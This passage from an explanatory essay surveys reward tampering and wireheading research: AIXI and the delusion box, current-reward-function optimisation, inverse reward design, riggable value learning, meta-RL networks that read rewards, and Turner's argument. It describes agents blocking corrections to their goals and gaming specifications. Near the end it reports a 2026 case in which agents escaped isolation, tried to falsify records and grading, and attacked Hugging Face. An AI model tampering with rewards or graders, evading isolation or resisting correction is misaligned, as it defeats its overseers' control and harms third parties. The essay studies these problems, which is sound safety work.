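Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, since doing so could lead to its death and a small long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's work. He did expect that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher. Ring and Orseau also studied agents that can die, by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a program that makes the box output 0 for ever. As long as its code survives, the reinforcement learner can have the box output 1, so it does best by acting like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The risk of death therefore gives it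 a reason to protect its code, but not to stop using the box.

The reinforcement learner can also replace only its reward and still observe the world, which helps it notice threats. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

These results depend on assumptions about what the agent can learn and do. Ring and Orseau present most of the results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for general AI. Such an agent would behave as designed, but its design includes nothing that people want from it. A hospital robot that maximised knowledge would have no reason to deliver medicines, and might withhold them to learn what happens.

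### A utility function instead of a reward signal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed removing the reward signal from the agent's goal. A reward maximiser makes deliveries only while deliveries are the best way to get reward. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, has a utility function U that scores a complete history h of its observations and actions:

value of action a = Σ(h) P(h | a) U(h)

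The agent still predicts the results of each action, but U(h) replaces AIXI's total of received rewards. Suppose U adds 1 for each delivery the robot observes, and the robot finds a socket through which it could set its reward to 100. An AIXI robot would use the socket. Dewey's robot gains nothing from it, because U does not depend on reward. It also gains nothing from rewriting U to give every history a score of 100, because it evaluates that plan with its current U, and the plan produces no extra deliveries for it to observe.

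It can still gain from false observations. If U counts deliveries that the camera shows, a recording of deliveries scores as well as real ones. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function of this kind, and it uses the delusion box. U also depends on actions, so the designer could give a low score to any history in which the robot interferes with its camera, but would have to anticipate every form of interference.

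### Tampering with the function and tampering with its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two ways of corrupting a reward. A reward process contains a function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and information about the world that the function takes as input:

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ)

Sₜ is the state of the world, and Θ (theta) is the settings of the reward function. Reward-function tampering changes Θ. For example, an agent might use a bug in a video game to rewrite the score, or send itself a software update that replaces the function with one that always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues compare such tampering to an experiment in which rats pressed a lever that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep. Input tampering gives the unchanged function false information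 about Sₜ, as the delusion box does.

The running example is a grid with one diamond and three rocks. At each step, the agent earns 1 for each diamond in the goal area and loses 1 for each rock there. Suppose the agent can also change the reward function so that each rock earns 1 too. The agent earns 1 per step if it moves only the diamond to the goal area, but 4 per step if it changes the function and then moves all four objects there. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive therefore prefers to tamper with the function.

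Everitt and colleagues propose current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, even if the function later changes. The tampering plan puts one diamond and three rocks in the goal area, which the current function scores as 1 − 3 = −2. The plan without tampering scores 1, so the agent leaves the function alone. Dewey's agent avoided rewriting U for the same reason, but current-RF optimisation can use an ordinary reward function that engineers update from time to time.

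Those updates cause another problem. Suppose the engineers realise that they want rocks after all and plan to correct the function tomorrow. An agent that judges its future behaviour by today's function can foresee that the correction will make it move rocks, which today's function penalises, so it has a reason to block the correction. Everitt and colleagues' solution is for the agent to plan as though it will keep pursuing today's function. The correction then doesn't change the agent's predicted score, so the agent has no reason to block it or bring it about. However, the agent may waste effort today by starting a job that it will abandon tomorrow.

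To check such claims, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the things they affect and the rewards. The agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from an action through that thing to a reward. Judging plans by the current reward function removes the direct path through future versions of the function. Planning as though the goal will stay the same also removes the path through the agent's later choices. Because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, the diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but can't show that there is one.

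Neither change stops input tampering. To prevent it, Everitt and colleagues use an idea from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of its camera. A utility function computed from the image returns 1, but one computed from the agent's beliefs returns 0, because the agent knows it is looking at a picture.

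This protection depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and worse accidents anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross mistakes, but a model could be accurate enough for everyday work and still be wrong about what the utility function measures, such as whether a patient is asleep or unconscious.

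Everitt and colleagues also exclude cases where the agent does well on a badly chosen reward without interfering with it. For example, a boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing the race has an intact reward function, so it would keep circling even if it judged its plans by the current function.

### A written reward as evidence

If the reward function may be wrong, an agent can treat it as a clue to what its designer wanted. Dewey's paper also describes agents that do this, which he calls value learners. They have a probability distribution over utility functions and update it as they gain experience:

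value of action a = Σ(h) P(h | a) Σ(U) P(U | h) U(h)

Under Dewey's formula, the agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future happened. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can bring its owner a sandwich at home or at work. If the drone learns on the way that its owner is at home, it should judge the trip by whether the sandwich got there. The formula does not specify how P(U | h) should work, and in particular what a reward is evidence of.

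*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers an answer for the case where an engineer writes the reward function. In its example, the engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works well when she tests it on maps with grass and dirt paths. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes her function literally may drive straight in, because the function includes no penalty for lava.

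The central assumption is that an engineer is likely to write a reward function if it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The function is therefore good evidence about what she wants there and poor evidence about anything else. The rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Write v for the weights she wrote, w for a possible set of true weights, and φ(v) for the average feature totals that the robot collects on the training map when it follows v. Then

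P(v | w) = exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) P(w)

In the first line, w · φ(v) is how good the robot's training behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β (beta) measures how skilled the engineer is at choosing reward functions. At β = 0 she picks at random, so her choice is no evidence about w. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function she could have written, so the probabilities total 1. The second line is Bayes' rule, where P(w) is the robot's initial belief in w and ∝ means "proportional to".

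Suppose the training map has two routes, six steps along a dirt path or four steps across a lawn. Every step reduces the reward by 1. The robot initially thinks each grass cell is equally likely to reduce it by 1 more or not to reduce it any further. The engineer could have written a reward function for either route, and she wrote one that leads the robot along the dirt path.

| Possible true reward | Dirt path | Lawn | Probability of writing this function, β = 1 |
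|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1 more | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| Grass costs nothing extra | −6 | −4 | 12% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass carries an extra penalty rises from 50% to 88%. Neither route contains lava, so the engineer would have been equally likely to write her function whether each lava cell carried no penalty or a penalty of 10. The robot's belief about lava therefore does not change, even if her function gives lava a weight of 0.

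Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that lava is harmful, and it can either cross two lava cells on a 4-step route or take an 8-step detour. Crossing scores −4 if lava is harmless and −24 if it isn't, an average of −6. The detour scores −8 either way, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities. If the robot judges each route by its worst case, it compares −24 with −8 and takes the detour. This is the worst-case rule from the multi-objective sections, but here the separate scores come from different guesses about one goal.

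Exact inference is usually impractical because calculating Z(w) requires working out what the robot would have done under every reward function the engineer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those functions. The other treats the robot's training behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times and applies an existing method for inferring goals from demonstrations.

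They tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland, training on maps without lava and testing on maps with it. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The literal robot drove through the lava, and the one using inverse reward design went round it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map some cells looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. The literal robot went to these cells, while the other went to a target that both sensors recognised.

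The harder versions had no feature for lava. Each terrain produced its own range of raw sensor readings, so the robot had to become cautious about readings unlike those the engineer had designed for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method still led the robot to avoid lava and substantially outperformed literal interpretation of the reward function.

Lavaland is good evidence that the method can handle an omission in principle, but the new terrain in these tests was in fact dangerous. A robot equally cautious about everything unfamiliar would also avoid a harmless new carpet, however long the detour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) proposes reducing such uncertainty by asking the designer to compare possible reward functions. The robot also needs an accurate description of the situations the engineer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she tested it on lava, it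 will take the zero in her function to mean that crossing is acceptable.

### Rewards that arrive during use

In inverse reward design, the evidence is a whole reward function that exists before the robot starts work. Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, uses the individual rewards an agent receives as it acts. The agent treats each reward as information about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function rather than the rewards.

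On its own, this doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. If a switch sets the reward to 1, a naive agent could take that reward as evidence that pressing the switch is valuable. Everitt and Hutter therefore have the agent predict each action's reward in two ways, from its experience of the reward signal and from its beliefs about what is valuable, and allow the action only if the predictions agree. Suppose the agent predicts from experience that pressing the switch will produce a reward of 1, but predicts from its beliefs that standing in an empty corridor beside a switch is worth about 0.2. The predictions disagree, so the agent may not press the switch, and nobody has to list pressing it as a form of tampering.

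The rule could also block harmless actions. If the agent's beliefs about value are poor, its predictions will disagree about some honest rewards too, and the rule will block the actions that would have corrected those beliefs.

### Steering what the agent learns

An agent that learns its goal from evidence may also be able to choose the evidence. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) warns that an agent's past values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong et al., 2020) describes how such an agent may push its learning in one direction, refuse to learn, make an effort to learn things it already knows, or choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering.

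One example can show most of these. Suppose the hospital robot starts with a 50% probability that the staff want speed and a 50% probability that they want quiet. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 if the goal is speed and 0 if it is quiet. Driving quietly earns 0 if the goal is speed and 6 if it is quiet. The robot can also ask the manager, who always answers "speed", or the night nurse, who always answers "quiet", but asking reduces its reward by 1 whatever the goal is. The engineers have programmed it to accept the first answer as the truth.

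If the robot doesn't ask anyone, its best plan is to drive fast, which earns 5 on average. If it asks the manager, speed becomes its goal and driving fast earns 10 − 1 = 9. If it asks the nurse, quiet becomes its goal and driving quietly earns 6 − 1 = 5. The robot therefore asks the manager, though it already knows the answer. Its plan earns 9 if the original goal was speed and −1 if it was quiet. Driving fast without asking would have earned 10 or 0, which is better in both cases.

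Armstrong and co-authors define two properties that would prevent this. One is that the learning process is unriggable, meaning that no policy can change the average of what the agent will come to believe about its goal. The robot's process fails this test because the robot can move the probability that its goal is speed to 100% by asking the manager, or to 0% by asking the nurse.

The other property, uninfluenceability, requires the agent to learn its goal by learning facts about its environment. In symbols,

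P(R | h) = Σ(μ) P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a possible reward function, h is the history so far, and μ (mu) is a possible environment. P(R | μ) says which goal is right in each environment, and the agent's actions can't alter it. They only help it find out which environment it is in.

In the hospital example, the fact to discover might be what the staff wanted before the robot arrived. The manager answers "speed" whatever the staff wanted, so the answer is no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. Asking would only incur a penalty of 1, so the robot drives fast without asking. It would still have a reason to consult someone whose answers depended on the facts.

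Armstrong and co-authors prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. In the approval button example from the first section, the robot starts with a 50% probability of speed and expects a press 55% of the time (the average of 80% and 30%). A press raises the probability of speed to about 73%, and no press lowers it to about 22%. The expected probability is therefore 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22, which is 50% again. A robot that updates correctly can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction it chooses, even though it can expect to learn something.

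The reverse isn't always true. Suppose a robot can look up the result of a hidden coin toss at either of two desks. At the left desk, heads means that its goal is speed and tails means quiet. At the right desk, the meanings are swapped. If the coin is fair, both desks give speed half the time, so the process is unriggable, yet the robot's choice of desk helps determine its goal. If the coin might instead always land heads, the desks' averages differ and the process is riggable. This is why Armstrong and co-authors can prove the reverse when the set of possible environments is large enough.

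A designer must also specify which facts determine the right goal. "What the staff want at the end of the month" is a poor choice, because the robot could spend the month persuading them to want something easy. Inverse reward design has an advantage here because its main evidence is a reward function that the engineer finished before the robot could influence her. A robot that learns from continuing approval has to distinguish approval that reveals what people want from approval it has produced through pressure or flattery. Armstrong (2015) reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this form may be too restrictive.

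### Where the reward is calculated

AIXI receives its reward from the environment, while Dewey's agent calculates its own score from what it observes. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, has argued on the social network X that reward belongs on the agent's side. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* credits this view to him and Hadi Vafaii, and argues that no animal has direct access to the world. A brain receives electrical signals and infers what caused them, much as it constructs colour from light. None of those signals is labelled as a reward, so the animal must also infer its rewards from changes in the world.

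Mathewson's *The Reward Problem* (2024) questions whether the textbook arrangement, in which the reward is calculated outside the agent, can work beyond the laboratory. Most research assumes that a meaningful reward is always available in any environment, usually because someone has programmed a function to calculate it. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if people have to write a new function for every new environment. Abel and colleagues also criticize the field for putting more effort into modelling environments than agents.

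Temporal-difference and policy-gradient updates use a numerical reward, and they work the same way whether a scoring program or another part of the agent calculates it. Goldberg's argument is persuasive as a description of animals, but it fits the training of language models less well, because a separate program or a person often calculates the score using information the model doesn't have, such as the correct answer.

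That information is one thing that changes if Goldberg is right. The reward in AIXI's percept can tell the agent something that the observation doesn't, as the nurse's score does when a patient is woken behind a closed door. An agent that calculates its reward only from its own observations can't learn about the patient this way. The nurse can still tell the robot what happened, but her message is then an ordinary observation, and the robot has to work out how much it matters. The natural approach is then to treat human feedback, including reward, as evidence.

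When an agent calculates its own scores, its design also determines whether it has one reward or several. If the environment emits a single number, that number already fixes the tradeoff between speed and safety. An agent that calculates its own scores can keep speed and safety separate, as in Byrnes's design, and combine them only when it compares plans. Goldberg's argument doesn't require keeping the scores separate, since an agent could also add them up as soon as it calculates them.

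The new location also leaves open what the agent should find rewarding. A common proposal for internal rewards is to reward surprise or failed predictions. The blog post criticises this by imagining a stone that produces a steady, endless stream of blood. After a day or two the stream is completely predictable, so an agent that seeks surprise would lose interest, but a scientist might spend a lifetime trying to explain it.

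Putting the calculation inside the agent does not necessarily make tampering easier, because the outer box in a textbook diagram is not a physical barrier. In Everitt and colleagues' examples, the reward function is a program on a computer, and a capable agent could reach it whether the diagram places it inside or outside the agent. Wherever the function runs, an agent has a reason to alter it if the agent maximises whatever number the function will output, but not if it judges its plans by the current function.

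## Networks that are shown their past rewards

AIXI receives its reward as an input by definition. A neural network receives it only if an engineer adds that input, which requires no change to the training method. Take two networks that have the same memory and the same policy-gradient training:

Reward-blind network: π(a | o, a₋, h; θ)

Reward-fed network: π(a | o, a₋, r₋, h; θ)

Here o is the latest observation, a₋ is the previous action, r₋ is the reward it earned, and h is the hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as the network's memory and is rewritten at every step. Networks with this kind of memory are called recurrent. During training, reward scales the updates to the weights θ of both networks. After training, the engineer freezes the weights, and reward no longer reaches the reward-blind network. It still enters the reward-fed network at every step, and through h it can affect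 everything that network does afterwards.

### A bandit with two arms

Suppose a gambling machine has two arms. Pulling one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8, and pulling the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. Otherwise the pull pays nothing. The better arm is equally likely to be the left or the right, and it stays the same for a whole episode. The payouts are the only clue to which arm is better.

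A frozen policy that doesn't receive reward as input averages 0.50 per pull, whichever arms it chooses. If it always pulls left, for example, it averages 0.8 in half of the episodes and 0.2 in the other half.

A frozen policy that reads its last reward can stay after a win and switch after a loss. Its first pull is a guess. If the guess is right, the arm pays 80% of the time and the policy stays. If the guess is wrong, the arm fails 80% of the time and the policy switches to the better one. Either way, every later pull is on the better arm with probability 0.8, so the average reward after the first pull is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

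With a memory it can do better still. Let a be 1 for the left arm and −1 for the right, let h start at 0, and after each pull set

h ← h + a(2r − 1)

A win on the left or a loss on the right raises h by 1, and the other two outcomes lower it by 1. The policy pulls left when h is positive, right when it is negative, and at random when it is 0. Its average reward is 0.72 per pull over the first ten pulls and 0.79 on the tenth. Knowing the better arm in advance would give 0.80. The formula is a small learning algorithm that runs without changing any weights.

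Training can produce such a rule without anyone programming it. If every training episode has a new machine, a tendency to stay with an arm after a win earns extra reward on average, while a fixed preference for one arm does not. Episodes in which the network happens to stay after wins have a positive advantage more often, so the update strengthens that tendency.

### RL² and its twin

Two groups described networks of this kind in November 2016. One of them, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave a network the current state, its last action, its last reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. The network keeps its memory across several episodes in the same environment and starts with an empty memory when the environment changes. The title is short for fast reinforcement learning through slow reinforcement learning. The slow learning is the policy-gradient training, which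 changes the weights over many environments, and the fast learning happens in the network's memory within one environment.

Training maximises the reward over all the episodes in an environment, so exploring early can increase the reward in later episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the need to explore is therefore implicit in the objective. One of Duan and colleagues' tests was a random maze with a hidden target, where each step gave a reward of −0.04 and reaching the target gave 1. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the next.

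They also tested RL² on bandits with more arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying 1. The table gives total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits. UCB1 is a standard method that favours arms with a high or still uncertain payoff. The Gittins index is the optimal solution to a closely related problem with no fixed end.

| Arms and pulls | Random | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
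| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched the hand-designed methods on short problems but did worse on the longest one. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it then did as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better learning rule than the slow training had produced.

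In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. It did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, another standard method, but worse than the Gittins index. The scores are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, which slightly overstates the method's performance, although Wang and colleagues picked the five on one half of the test and scored them on the other. When they removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance on every bandit task, as expected from the arithmetic for the reward-blind policy.

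That control gives such a clear result because reward is the only clue in a bandit task. A reward input helps only when it carries information that the other inputs lack. If the hospital robot can see a wet floor, it may be able to avoid the shortcut without reading any score.

A network that depends on its scores has to keep receiving them, as do the multi-objective agents that track running totals. The policy that switches after a loss averages 0.50 if the scorer gets stuck at either 0, where the policy alternates between the arms, or 1, where it stays on the first arm it tried.

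### Pain and pleasure units

The networks of 2016 read one number. An earlier design had room for several. In 1990, Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, described a recurrent control network with "one or more" ordinary input units set aside to report reinforcement, which he called pain and pleasure units. Each has a fixed desired value. A second network, the model, learns to predict all the controller's inputs, including pain and pleasure, from its actions. The controller's weights then change so as to reduce, over time, the sum

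Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the activity of pain or pleasure unit i and cᵢ is its desired value. The gradient runs backwards through the model, which supplies an estimate of how each action affects each unit.

Schmidhuber's reward is both a vector and an observed reward. It becomes one number only in the sum above, which is non-linear. If the desired values are 0, pains of 2 and 0 give a sum of 4, while pains of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, so the controller gains most by reducing the worst pain.

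Schmidhuber also added what he called a vector-valued adaptive critic, which makes a separate temporal-difference prediction for each kind of pain. He noted that earlier critics had been scalar. On a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the critic predicted four kinds of pain, one for each end of the track the cart could hit and one for each direction the pole could fall. All five runs produced an attempt lasting over 30,000 steps after at most 750 failures. An earlier method had needed more than 7,000 failures to reach about 29,000 steps.

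This is an early result in favour of separate predictions, but the two methods also differed in other ways, and there were only five runs. It also does not test what the pain inputs contribute by themselves. In Schmidhuber's main algorithm the weights change at every step, so a controller may improve through its weights, its memory or both. Experiments in 2016 separated the effects of weights and memory by using networks whose weights were frozen.

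### Scores in a language model's prompt

A language model can also read past rewards, because an engineer can write them into its prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, a title borrowed from the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. Their method has a short loop:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. A scorer rates the attempt, and the program adds the attempt and its score to the prompt, with the word "Reward" in front of the number.
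3. The model tries again, with all its earlier attempts and scores in view. In alternate rounds, the prompt asks for something different from every earlier attempt or for the best answer it can build from the high-scoring ones.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 works. Song and colleagues gave 100 such problems to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and allowed 50 rounds, without changing the model's weights. The same model, with a different prompt, supplied the rewards by rating each step from 0 (24 is out of reach) to 3 (24 is certain). At least one attempt was right on 90% of the problems. Sampling 50 independent attempts and picking the best with a perfect checker reached 49%, and two methods that have the model criticise its attempts in words reached 47% and 44%.

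The gain might come from seeing old attempts and avoiding them, rather than from the scores. To test this, Song and colleagues tried leaving the scores out and just asking for something different each time, and also tried setting every score to 0. Both did worse, which suggests the scores help, but each control also changed something else. Leaving the scores out also removed the rounds that build on the best attempts, and setting them to 0 marked good attempts as failures.

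Their best evidence comes from another task, in which the model had to write the abstracts of scientific papers that appeared after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the model had recovered. Its scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while those from independent sampling and verbal self-criticism soon levelled off. This is hard to explain unless the model made some use of the reward.

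In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) added a missing control by showing the model false scores. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model programming problems and simulated science experiments in text. As the model's attempts accumulated in its prompt, their scores were true, reversed (so the best attempt appeared worst), random or absent. All four conditions beat sampling without any history of attempts. Random and absent scores did about as well as true ones. Reversed scores did slightly worse on the programming problems but still well above sampling without history.

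A second experiment kept the earlier attempts fixed and changed only the scores. It tested six models on 30 problems from each of two programming sets, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the history with true scores brought no improvement. In 133, it helped, but random or reversed scores did at least as well. True scores beat both in only 14 pairs.

That last figure is weaker evidence against the reward than it seems, because Kwon and colleagues count a tie against it. If scores made no difference and the three conditions never tied, true scores should still do best in at least a third of the 147 cases with an improvement, or about 49. So there must have been many ties, probably because a model often solves a short programming problem equally well under every condition.

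They also measured how often the model repeats a program from its history. It saw ten earlier programs for each problem, and Kwon and colleagues tracked the best and the worst of them:

| What the prompt shows | Repeats the worst program | Repeats the best program |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier programs | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
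| The same, with this program's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change is in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the model does use the score. But when a bad program is already in the prompt, a low score only slightly reduces the model's tendency to repeat it. Based on the probability of the worst program, Kwon and colleagues put the effect of the reward at about 14% of the effect of showing the program. The reward matters more for the best program. In the table, showing that program adds 0.7 points and including its score adds another 1.2. Position matters more than either showing the program or scoring it. The model repeated the best program 13.2% of the time when it came last in the prompt.

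Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models are mostly imitating examples, even though the behavior looks like reinforcement learning. Explicit instructions to explore, to build on high-scoring attempts or to reason about the scores did not change the result. Their models were fairly small, and they leave open whether larger models, other prompts or models trained for the purpose would use rewards more. Song and colleagues used mostly different tasks and put as many earlier attempts in the prompt as would fit, while Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten. Those differences may explain part of the disagreement.

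Removing the reward input reduced Wang and colleagues' recurrent network to chance, while removing rewards from a language model's prompt changed little. The recurrent network had trained on thousands of episodes in which it could do well only by using the reward. A language model has learned mostly from text, where copying the pattern of earlier examples usually works and few documents contain a list of attempts with scores.

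Better use of such scores would also bring risks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) studies a loop in which the model sees its reward after each attempt and, if the reward is low, must reflect on how to raise it. The paper warns that this can lead to specification gaming, where a model raises its score in ways the designer did not intend. The loop doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer who tested only first attempts could miss the problem.

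### Is reward the trained network's goal?

A network can depend on reward for its training, and even read it as input, without having reward as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued for this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to put rubbish in a bin would qualify if it chose to press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

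Turner expects that most trained agents would not press their own reward button. Suppose a person presses the button whenever the agent bins some rubbish. Each press strengthens whatever was going on in the network at the time, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. Later the agent becomes capable enough to understand the button. It could then press the button itself, but that would only strengthen its tendency to press buttons. Nothing in its training has favoured pressing buttons, and doing so would make it bin less rubbish. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the grooves need not have anything to do with reward.

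Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek the goal, red things or reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people pursue other things.

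There are also proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, which would include pressing the button if that gives the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so Turner argues that the proofs have little relevance to real agents.

He concedes that AIXI maximises reward by definition and that some people care about pleasure for its own sake. He also expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. These include PPO, long a standard method for training language models.

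I think the central argument is a good reason not to assume that reward becomes the goal. It is a weaker reason to predict that reward won't become the goal, because so much depends on what the network is already computing when the reward arrives. Turner himself gives the exception of a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, which strengthens that thought along with the others. His rubbish-collecting agent starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and examiners before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner says that he had not yet tried to analyse that case.

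A network that receives its past rewards as input is another exception, because it has to compute with reward to perform its task. In a loose analogy with evolution, if our ancestors had been born with a dial that showed their reproductive success, they might have come to care about the dial.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "reinforcement learning agent", which can mean a system trained with reward or a system that tries to maximise reward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has proposed calling the first an RL-trained agent and the second a reward-maximiser. AIXI is a reward-maximiser, but it wasn't trained with reward. A language model trained with GRPO is RL-trained, and whether it is also a reward-maximiser is an open question. Wei Dai suggested that an agent is less likely to become a reward-maximiser if it has no direct access to its step-by-step rewards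 during training.

### Changing the number on the display

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposed training an agent with its previous reward as part of its observation, then altering that observed reward at test time. The experiment would measure how far the agent keeps pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the new one. Nobody seems to have published a result for exactly this experiment. Wang and colleagues removed the reward input without giving it a new meaning, and Kwon and colleagues reversed scores for models that had not learned their behaviour from those scores.

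The two-armed bandit shows roughly what to expect and why the result would be hard to interpret. If the frozen policy that stays after a win and switches after a loss is shown 0 for every win and 1 for every loss, it leaves the better arm after 80% of its pulls there and the worse arm after 20%. It therefore spends 80% of its pulls on the worse arm. Its real payout falls from 0.68 to 0.32, while the displayed reward still averages 0.68.

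The whole policy is a rule with two cases. It followed the display and gave up the payout, which looks like a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, but it would behave the same way if it were using the display as evidence about which arm gives the payout. Similarly, a driver with a broken fuel gauge can run out of petrol without wanting the needle to point to "full".

To test whether the network treats the display as a clue to its earnings or as a goal, it needs another way of telling what it has earned. Suppose each payout also drops a visible coin into a tray, and the coins and display always agree in training. At test time, one arm drops coins but displays 0, and the other displays 1 but drops nothing. If the network chooses the coins, the display was only a clue. If it chooses the display, then the display controls its choices, though perhaps only in this familiar setting. If the network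 gave up several payouts to reach a new switch that set the display to 1, that would be stronger evidence that the display is a goal.

### Models that reason about their graders

Current language models can take their scores into account without a reward input, because they can reason about how someone is likely to grade them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* measures this with a simple task. The prompt contains a hint that connects giving an odd number to a field called "reward", and the experimenters count how often the model follows the hint. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in reinforcement learning followed it more often than an earlier version or the released version.

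The model's behaviour depends on what the field's name means, not just on how conspicuous the hint is. Over the course of training, it increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but it did not follow it when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to information about reward. It is weaker evidence that reward is the model's goal, because a field called "reward" also suggests what the person who set the task wants.

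A much larger case comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a channel that agents had found. About 700 agents joined the attack.

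Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. Many thought this was not enough, because they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to replace the target program, falsify their records or tamper with the grading. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

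As METR understands it, OpenAI had not put that check in place, so the flags would have passed. The agents were responding to a grader that existed only in their reasoning. Their belief in it did not come from a reward input, and seeing their real scores might have corrected it.

This is strong evidence that models can work out what a scorer rewards and go to great lengths to satisfy it, even when they recognise that the actions are outside their task. It is also evidence against any reading of Turner's essay that implies such behaviour should be rare in trained systems.

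This doesn't establish that the agents wanted reward. Passing an evaluation need not update the weights, so there may have been no reward in the technical sense for them to gain. They may have been pursuing something that would have accompanied reward throughout their training, such as completing the assignment or getting a pass on record. Some also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own score.

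Turner's definition also requires a choice between solving the problem and getting the grade, which most of these agents never had. On an impossible task, an agent can only pass without solving the problem or fail. Testing whether it prefers the grade would require a task it can solve and a scorer that it knows will mark the honest solution wrong.

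## Asking a network for a chosen reward

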